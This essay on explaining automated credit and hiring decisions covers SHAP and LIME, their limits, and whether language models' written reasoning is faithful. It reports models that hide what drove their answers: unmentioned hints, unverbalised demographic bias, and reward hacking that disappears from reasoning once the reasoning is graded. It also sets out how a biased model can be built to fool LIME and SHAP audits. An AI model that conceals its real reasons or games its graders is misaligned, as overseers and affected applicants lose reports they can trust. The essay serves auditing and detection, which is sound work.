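The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each gets credit for the amount by which earnings rise when they join. That amount can depend on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

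In the simplest version, the inputs are the team. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and replaces her values with the real applicant's, one input at a time. The share of input i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. |S| and |F| are the numbers of inputs in S and F, and ! means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The last bracket is the change in score when input i changes from its reference value to the applicant's value, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

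Suppose the lender takes off 10 extra points from anyone who earns under 35,000 euros and has missed more than one payment. The applicant's score drops from 10 to 0. The reference applicant earns 40,000 euros, has missed one payment and scores 30. Switching income to the applicant's value first lowers the score from 30 to 20, and then switching missed payments lowers it from 20 to 0, so income gets −10 and missed payments −20. In the other order, missed payments get −10 and income −20. The average is −15 each. The extra deduction depends on both inputs, and the Shapley method splits it equally between them.

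Two inputs have only two possible orders, but with 40 inputs, the formula for a single share sums over about 550 billion sets of inputs. Practical programs therefore sample some of these sets or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score, Shapley values, meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof applies only after someone has decided what counts as absent, and different decisions lead to different Shapley values.

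### The choice of reference applicant

Return to the lender's original formula, S = income in thousands − 10 × missed payments, in which the inputs do not interact. Each Shapley share is then the coefficient times the distance from the reference:

φ_i = w_i · (x_i − r_i)

where w_i is the weight of the input in the formula, x_i the applicant's value and r_i the reference value. The applicant earns 30,000 euros, has missed two payments and scores 10. Here are her shares against three reference applicants:

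| Reference applicant | Reference score | Share of income | Share of missed payments | "Main reason" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40,000, one missed payment | 30 | −10 | −10 | A tie |
| Income 60,000, one missed payment | 50 | −30 | −10 | Income |
| Income 30,000, no missed payments | 30 | 0 | −20 | Missed payments |

The model, the applicant and the method are the same in every row, but the main reason for her refusal changes. The arithmetic in each row is right, because a share only accounts for the difference between her and the reference applicant in that row. "Your income lowered your score by 30 points compared with an income of 60,000 euros" is faithful, but "The main reason was your income" has no definite meaning because it leaves out the comparison.

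Requiring the lender to use a reference applicant who only just gets the loan would not fix this, because more than one applicant can fit that description. An applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and two missed payments scores exactly 20, and so does one with 30,000 euros and one missed payment. The whole shortfall is due to income if the lender uses the first as its reference, and to missed payments if it uses the second. A lender could name its reference in the letter and use the same one for everybody, which would at least stop it from choosing a convenient reference for each complaint.

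In practice the reference is usually a set of people, such as past applicants, which makes the choice of reference harder to notice. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) built an example with two groups of people. When they switched the reference from one group to everybody, nearly all the responsibility moved from one input to another.

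Analysts must also decide how to choose values for the inputs that have not yet been added. The interventional variant of SHAP draws these values without regard to the inputs already present, while the observational variant draws values that usually occur with them. If people in a certain postcode tend to miss payments, the observational variant can give the postcode a share even when the model never uses it. An applicant who read that her postcode had counted against her might then complain about something the lender had not done. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the simple formula above holds only for the interventional variant.

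### Methods that give different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

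The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models for four datasets. One model was a neural network that rated criminal defendants from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same place less than a tenth of the time. But on images, where the inputs were patches of the picture, LIME and SHAP produced very similar rankings (a correlation of 0.90).

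Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. LIME measures how the score changes near the applicant, and SHAP measures how she differs from a reference population, so they can disagree for the same reason that the rows of the table do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. Analysts would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree without giving the applicant the information she wants.

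The choice of explanation method matters most when whoever chooses it has something to gain. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the truth about the model, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A developer looking for bugs is in a cooperative setting. A lender explaining a refusal is in an adversarial one, because it knows the applicant may use the explanation against it.

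Such a lender has many explanations to choose from. When Bordt and colleagues explained a single prediction about one person with four methods, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 inputs, while another method attributed the largest share to the ninth. A lender can also choose between models. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations even where the predictions matched. On a breast cancer dataset, the explanations of a 96% accurate classifier were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

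Each of these choices is defensible, so an outside examiner would struggle to show that a lender had made them in bad faith. The experiments show only what a lender could do. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run test cases through the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. A refused applicant usually can't run test cases.

### Disguising a biased model

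A dishonest lender could also build a model to mislead the explanation methods. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. Both methods run artificial records through the model, and many of these look unlike real people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The researchers trained a program to tell artificial records from real ones, then combined two models:

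e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased model and ψ (psi) is an innocent-looking one. Real people's cases mostly go to f, while queries from LIME and SHAP mostly go to ψ. In the tests, f used only race, or only sex in the credit data, and ψ used one or two other inputs as decoys. The table shows the share of test cases in which race or sex no longer ranked first in the explanation after ψ was added.

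| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| 1,994 American communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

The combined model built to hide its bias from SHAP matched the biased model in only 75% to 91% of test cases, depending on the dataset, so it discriminated less consistently. The version built to hide its bias from LIME matched the biased model in every test case, but it did not hide the bias from SHAP, so an auditor would benefit from running both methods.

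On the defendants' records, f predicted high risk for every African American and for nobody else. LIME and SHAP failed to reveal this, but a simple table of the ratings by race would have made it obvious.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly, even when no one is committing fraud. Their reason is that observational data cannot settle the question without assumptions about causes. The argument concerns methods that treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. An auditor who can inspect the model's internal workings has more evidence, if the model is simple enough to follow.

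### What attributions cannot show

Even an honest lender's explanation has limits. An applicant who reads that her income counted against her will probably infer that a small raise would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail to improve on a guess.

Suppose two models each add up separate effects for each input. In the first, the score rises by 1 point with every thousand euros of income. In the second, it falls between 30,000 and 35,000 euros and then climbs steeply, matching the first model at 30,000 and 60,000. For an applicant who earns 30,000 euros, compared with a reference income of 60,000, income gets a share of −30 in both models. But a raise to 32,000 would help her in the first model and hurt her in the second, and she cannot tell from the share which model was used.

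The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the gap from the reference, and linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP is both. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model's score rises or falls near the applicant. Then, for models flexible enough to include pairs like the one above,

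sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the guaranteed chances of being right when the score falls and when it rises. A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

A worst-case theorem does not show how well these methods work on ordinary models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. SHAP did about as well as guessing in nearly all the tests. On tabular data, LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better, but on images they too did no better than guessing. The experiments covered only neural networks, not models built from decision trees. The problem does not arise for linear models, because each input has the same weight in every case.

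The researchers' alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again, which works but can take many runs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a model was sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms. A bank's computer can do that easily, so the main obstacle for an applicant is getting permission to run the tests.

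Later work shows that attribution can fail in even simpler cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated inputs can make ordinary attribution fail for very simple functions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. For instance, salary and monthly bank deposits carry almost the same information, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. If the lender retrains and gets the other model, a faithful ranking has to change, so a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models. The lender can avoid this problem by not ranking the two inputs against each other. *Sum-of-Parts* similarly recommends giving shares to groups of inputs, and "your earnings, as shown by your salary and deposits" would probably also make a better letter.

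Sovrano and colleagues nevertheless give SHAP five out of five both for naming only inputs that influence the output and for missing none, while LIME gets two out of five for each. The researchers assigned these scores based on the literature, not on measurements. SHAP's scores also fit its interventional variant better than its observational one. The scores are compatible with the impossibility results, because a method can identify the inputs that mattered without revealing what would happen if one of them changed.

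### Models simple enough to read

Rudin would replace complex models in high-stakes decisions with models that people can read, rather than try to explain the complex ones. The lender's formula is completely faithful because it is its own explanation. An explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the model perfectly, the lender could use it in place of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them.

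Even a one-line summary of a readable model can mislead. The three "main reasons" in the table all came from a formula that anyone can follow, so the lender has to hand over the formula itself. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a weighted sum of hundreds of inputs, even if they can inspect each weight. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing. Researchers once believed this of attention, a component of language models that gives each word a weight, but later studies cast doubt on whether those weights are faithful explanations.

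Simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past convictions, once analysts have prepared the data properly. Rudin therefore calls the usual objection that readable models make more mistakes a myth, at least for such data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%, and analysts gained more by reading the models and correcting errors they found in the data. A model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of COMPAS assessments will contain at least one error.

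These comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot show what a lender would lose today. In the more recent FT Longitude survey, most bank executives were willing to consider giving up transparency for performance, but the survey did not measure whether they would gain any. Complex models have a clear advantage with images and text, but credit files are mostly tables, where Rudin's case is strongest. A lender that claims to need hundreds of trees should therefore be able to show the difference by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing them on borrowers left out of the training data.

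The result matters to applicants as well as to the lender. If the readable model is wrong one percentage point more often, it will make 1,000 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions, including refusals of some people who would have repaid. Those applicants might well prefer the opaque model. If the difference is a tenth of that, applicants seem to have much less reason to give up an explanation they can check.

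Lenders can also make a complex model partly interpretable by constraining it so that, other things being equal, a higher income never lowers the score. Nobody could read the whole model, but the constraint rules out the dip between 30,000 and 35,000 euros, so the lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a raise would not count against her.

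## Reasons written by language models

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can ask the model to explain a rejection instead of using LIME or SHAP. The model might answer, "The candidate lacks recent experience with cloud software." This is easier to read than a chart scoring 40 factors, but it may have nothing to do with why the model rejected the candidate.

A language model generates a reason for a decision the same way it generates any other text, piece by piece, each time calculating which continuations are likely given the text so far. Developers adjust the model to produce more of the answers that people or grading programs rate highly. These raters usually see the text but not the calculation behind it, so a reason that only sounds right can be rated as highly as a true one.

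### Reasoning before the answer and rationales after it

If an employer asks a language model for a decision first and a reason afterwards, the model outputs a decision, such as "No", and then writes a reason that fits it. That reason cannot have contributed to the decision, because it did not exist yet. It may still be accurate, as an outsider's guess may be.

The employer can instead have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. With x for the application, c for the reasoning and y for the decision, the two steps are

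c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

where "~" means that the model M draws the text at random from the continuations it considers likely. The decision now depends on the reasoning, so the reasoning can make a real difference. But x is still there in the second step, with the applicant's name at the top. The name can affect the decision directly, or it can affect the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this might happen with a hint about the right answer: the hint's influence builds up mostly in silence as the model writes. A name might similarly make each sentence about a career a little more generous.

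A model's written reasoning can also come too late to affect its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence from models' internal activity that some settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning afterwards.

### Changing one detail

Nobody can look up the true cause of a language model's decision, so researchers test its stated reasons by changing one detail of the input, then checking whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that detail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this test to find "unverbalised biases", which are factors that shift a model's decisions without appearing as justifications in its reasoning. The paper uses "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

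Suppose an employer wants to know whether gender affects its screening model's decisions. It takes 1,000 applications, makes two otherwise identical versions of each, one with a woman's name and pronouns and one with a man's, and runs them all through the model. The model makes the same decision for both versions in 920 pairs, accepts only the woman in 60, and accepts only the man in 20.

The effect is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points in favour of women. Language models give somewhat random answers, so some decisions would have flipped even between identical applications. But random flips should go both ways about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

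(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 20 less than once in 100,000 tries. An employer that tests many details needs a stricter cut-off, because otherwise one test in 20 would raise a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% by the number of details they tested.

Finally, the employer reads the reasoning in the 80 pairs where the decision flipped. If gender appears as a consideration in 8 of them, the rate of mention is 10%. This is below the researchers' limit of 30%, so the bias would count as unverbalised.

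The test shows that gender changed some decisions, but not which ones. If chance produced the 20 flips towards men, it probably also produced about 20 of the 60 flips towards women, and there is no way to tell from the data which 20.

### Models that used hints without saying so

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a version of this test on models trained to reason at length before they answer. They put six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that the reasoning is honest. When training rewarded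 the models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but the exact figures depend on how the cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

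Reasoning models often write their reasoning in a separate "thinking" text before writing an answer for the user. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking texts but only 28.6% of answers. A rejected applicant would normally receive an explanation based on the answer. An employer that wants to know what influenced the model should therefore keep the thinking text, if the supplier provides it.

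Some researchers think this kind of test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a hint might prompt a model to look for arguments for one answer, and those arguments might then lead it to that answer. The reasoning would be accurate but incomplete. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a record of steps, but it does not help someone whose name led the model to look for arguments against her.

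### Race and gender in hiring and lending

The hints were artificial, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a more ordinary influence. They gave models 111 real résumés for IT jobs and varied only the names and pronouns, to suggest different races and genders. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias until the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from the company description.

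The researchers searched the reasoning by keyword and with another model, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where Black and female candidates had a 10 to 11 point advantage. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge the candidate's race or gender in any of these cases.

One of the 63 belonged to an IT specialist with a military background. Under the name Tamika Williams, the candidate got an interview. The explanation was that the skills were transferable, although all the experience was in government and the résumé's format could be better. Under the name Todd Baker, the same résumé was rejected for its format, the government experience and a lack of work at modern technology companies. Most readers would accept either explanation, and only someone who saw both would notice that the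 same facts had supported opposite decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives the largest percentage-point shift towards women that each model's reasoning left unmentioned. A dash means the procedure found no such shift, either because gender had no clear effect or because the reasoning mentioned gender too often for the shift to count as unmentioned.

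| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 2.1 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.1 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | – | – |

All the race effects the procedure found favoured minority applicants. The procedure also found effects that few auditors would think to look for. For example, a formal tone in the application raised the two Gemma models' loan approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

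Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, the reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it concluded that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

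Despite the dashes for Grok, its decisions may depend on race, because it passes the test partly by mentioning race often. Its reasoning brought up demographics far more than other models' reasoning did. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. The procedure counts even a dismissal, such as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", as a mention.

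Another weakness of the procedure is that a language model writes the altered applications and may change more than it should. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this and similar reasons, but some flawed ones may have remained. However, when the researchers gave a model secret biases, the procedure detected 85% of them.

Other experiments found advantages for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. The average estimate for the male versions was 0.98% to 2.82% higher, depending on the model and the role it was told to play. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. But in a smaller test with identical descriptions, a man's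 name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for some models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), 18 models compared and scored 4,100 résumés written for Singapore. The résumés had no names, but the languages, hobbies and volunteering they listed indicated ethnicity and gender. The models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men.

An employer therefore can't infer from a model's results on one task that it will be fair on another, or even guess which group it will favour. These rates also aren't a guide to the newest models, because the studies by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier.

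Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions. When Karvonen and Marks had three commercial models reason before answering, a racial gap of 6 to 9 points disappeared, but it returned when they told the models to be highly selective. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may make bias worse. If an employer tests its model without explanations and then turns them on to write letters to applicants, the test results may not apply to the system it uses.

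### Penalising the wrong words

An employer that finds "may be too old for this team" in its model's reasoning will want to get rid of such sentences, and could train the model to avoid them. Google has published evidence of the effects this kind of training can have.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the grading covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model takes a shortcut to a good grade without properly doing the task. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted with the other results in Cheng, 2026,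 *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the model to mention them less often.

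A milder pressure may have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks where they could cheat. They trained some of the models with a standard KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to what they were before training. These models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

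Although these experiments did not involve hiring, they suggest that if an employer penalised a model for every mention of age, the model would learn to leave age out of its reasons but might still use it. Deleting those mentions after the model has written them would not teach the model anything, but it would remove the employer's best clue that the model was using age. It is safer to correct the decisions without penalising or filtering the reasons.

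### What written reasoning is still good for

Written reasoning is still worth considering. In a comparison that Young cites, models that reason at length appear to mention hints more often than models that do not. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can help catch misbehaviour even when it records the computation imperfectly. When a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write those steps down, and a reader can follow them.

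A model can usually screen a résumé by answering "Yes" or "No" without writing any reasoning, so it doesn't need to put the real considerations into the text. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this is why they found no sign of bias in the written reasoning. Training models to reason may not solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues tested loan applications on QwQ-32B, which has such training, and on a similar model without it, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in each.

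A decision-maker can learn more from what a model's reasoning contains than from what it leaves out. A phrase such as "too old for this team" is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of any such phrase is very weak evidence that age played no part.

### Checks before the letter goes out

The employer can start by comparing the stated reason with the file. If the letter gives an applicant's lack of cloud experience as the reason, but her résumé lists three years of it, the reason is false regardless of what produced the decision. This check takes little effort, but it only catches factual errors, and every fact in the letter to Todd Baker could be correct.

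A stronger check is to change the factor that the model called decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes this test of written reasoning. The employer adds cloud experience to the résumé and resubmits it to the model. If the model still rejects the applicant, the missing experience was not enough to explain the rejection, and telling her to acquire some would be misleading.

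One run isn't enough, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, 26 of 30 responses misstated what a short piece of code did. After the researchers renamed two misleading labels in the code, 1 of 30 made the mistake. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that when a cheaper model ran it. An employer could afford this for applicants who ask for an explanation, and perhaps for everyone it rejects.

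But 30 runs of each version can detect only a large effect. If the model accepts an applicant about half the time, changing her name would have to shift that rate by around 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The shifts in the table are between 1.7 and 6 points, so the employer has to swap names across hundreds or thousands of applications to detect them, as in the test described earlier. The employer needs both checks because the large test can show that gender affects decisions, but not whether it affected the decision about a particular applicant.

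Looking inside a model is not yet a substitute for the reasons it writes. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, then asked the agent to predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the transcript alone.

If the employer finds a bias, it may be able to remove it from the decision. Karvonen and Marks located the internal signals that differed most between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, and set them to the midpoint for every candidate. This brought the gaps between groups below 2.5 points in the four models they altered, but slightly reduced the models' general ability. Reasons that leave out race would then be less misleading, because race would matter less to the decision. The method requires access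 to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have.

An employer could also use the language model only to extract facts from each résumé, such as years of experience, and then decide by applying a written rule to those facts. Staff would still need to check the extracted facts, but the reason in the letter would come from the rule.

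## Whether the affected person understands the explanation

Even if the employer has made these checks and the reason in its letter is true, the applicant may not understand it. An explanation passes the second of the four tests, understandability, only if she can draw correct conclusions from it. Many studies measure something else, such as whether people like an explanation or find the decision fairer after reading it.

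### Testing what people can do

The computer scientist Miller (2019) defines understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a decision knows why it came out as it did and how different inputs would have changed it. A lender can test for this by showing people a refusal letter, then asking them to predict the outcome of a changed case, find a mistake in a worked decision, or pick the facts the lender used from a list.

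Whether a test reveals a misunderstanding depends on the cases it includes. The simple lender described earlier subtracts 10 points per missed payment from income in thousands of euros and requires a score of 20. If it writes only "You missed payments", the applicant may conclude that people with two missed payments never get a loan and people with none always do. She would be wrong about someone with two missed payments and an income of 40,000 euros, who scores 20 and gets the loan, and about someone with no missed payments and an income of 15,000 euros, who scores 15 and is refused. A test about high earners with no missed payments would not reveal her error, because people can get those cases right by common sense. The lender should therefore give the same test to people who have not seen the letter and compare the results. It should also include enough cases, because someone who guesses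 on ten yes-or-no predictions gets eight or more right about 5% of the time.

People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. A short formula for apartment prices helped people predict the model's output, but those who saw the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes.

Understanding also differs from trust and from acceptance. An applicant can understand exactly why the lender refused her and still think the rule is outrageous. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, asked 58 people to rate explanations of loan refusals. Ratings of understandability correlated with trust at 0.41 and with the fairness of the procedure at 0.23, the latter too low to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. These ratings recorded only whether people said they understood. Such ratings can also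 mix understanding with fairness. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), users often equated "understandable" decisions with "fair" ones.

### What people expect when they ask why

Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. One of the main findings is that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another, though they often don't mention the alternative.

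An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know why she was refused when she expected approval, and the answer is that she was 10 points short. She may want to know why the lender refused her but approved her brother, who earns the same, and the answer is her two missed payments. Or she may have got a loan last year and want to know what has changed since. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that these comparative questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only needs to know the difference between two cases. The comparison she names also determines which reference applicant a feature attribution should use.

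People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes, and they rarely want all of them. A short letter is therefore reasonable, but it lets the lender choose the least embarrassing cause. Statistics alone tend to disappoint people. An applicant who is told "others like you defaulted" will probably not be satisfied unless the lender can also explain why people like her default.

Finally, people usually explain things in conversation, adjusting to what the other person already believes, which a form letter cannot do. However, Miller's survey mostly describes how people explain everyday events to each other, so it is better evidence of what people look for in an explanation than of what would help them understand a credit model.

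### Three ways to explain an Austrian algorithm

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) compares a written explanation with a conversation and an interactive web page. All three explained an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, had planned to use to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work. The agency piloted it briefly in 2018 but never put it into regular use. People with medium chances would have received the usual support, such as training. Those with high chances would have received less, and the agency would have referred those with low chances to another facility.

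The 30 participants, ten for each format, saw the same flowchart about a fictional job-seeker called Hannah. The algorithm compares her with a standard group, young men with secondary education, and gives each of her attributes a weight. It adds the weights up to a total z and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A second model estimates her long-term chances in the same way. Simple rules then assign her to a group, and an employee confirms or corrects the result.

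Converting the total into a percentage chance is harder to follow than adding up the weights. Suppose an attribute has a weight of −0.5. It lowers the chance of work from 50% to 38% for a person whose total would otherwise be 0, and from 88% to 82% for a person whose total would otherwise be 2. The drop is 12 percentage points for the first person and 6 for the second, so no single number of percentage points describes the attribute's effect.

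After the explanation, participants estimated the chances of three job-seekers and judged whether the decisions about them were fair. They then described how the algorithm would handle a new case, and explained why it had ranked a man without care duties above a similar woman who had them. (The algorithm counted care duties only for women.) These are good tests of understanding, but instead of marking the answers right or wrong, the researchers looked for six signs of understanding, including explaining, applying, empathising and reflecting on oneself. Nobody showed all six, but several people combined up to four in one answer.

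The format of the explanation made only a limited difference overall. People who read the written version had more trouble than the others, and several remarked on the amount of text. One car mechanic in this group said of the algorithm, "they simply take the data and… I don't know how to explain it". He called one classification fair "because I was of the same opinion". Another mechanic, who heard the explanation in conversation, said the algorithm's estimate was too low and wondered whether the employee was inexperienced. Of the 20 people who had the conversation or the web page, only one would have preferred text.

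Participants in the conversation group talked more and were more likely to empathise and to reflect on themselves. But three of the ten were looking for work at the time, and nobody in the text group was. Job-seekers tended to respond with empathy anyway, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference. The sample was also well educated, with 22 university graduates, and people with less education forgot more of the explanation. Participants could not look back at the explanation during the tasks, whereas people can reread a refusal letter, so the study may slightly underestimate how well text works. Still, nothing in the results suggests that text, which most affected people get, is the best choice.

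### Questions that technical explanations leave open

Schmude and colleagues later interviewed 24 people. Each participant had 15 minutes to ask questions about the AMS algorithm or the health wristband, then another 15 with a list of questions that AI developers and designers had supplied for an earlier study. The researchers compiled the results into a catalogue of what lay people want to know. The table lists some of these questions and shows which were already on the experts' list.

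| Topic | Examples from the catalogue | On the experts' list? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | What features does the system consider, and why? What mistakes is it likely to make? | Yes |
| Data | What is the source of the training data? | Yes |
| Data | Are the data correct, representative and safe? | No |
| Use | How would the system handle this case? How does it fit into existing structures? How could people misuse it? | No |
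| Context | What is the intention behind it? What are the consequences? Who is responsible? | No |

Participants asked 187 questions about specifications and 89 about use. These counts overstate their interest in technical detail, because they asked many of the questions about specifications only after seeing the experts' list. However, most people who asked which features the employment algorithm used had thought of that question themselves.

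A feature attribution such as LIME or SHAP shows which features counted in a case, which answers part of one question in the table. A job-seeker cannot learn from it why the agency wants the system, whether the data about her are correct, or who is responsible. It also leaves unanswered the counsellor's question, "What are the options for correction?" A lender could answer most of these questions in a page of ordinary prose, without any special method. It might prefer not to, because the truthful answer about its intentions could be that the system saves money.

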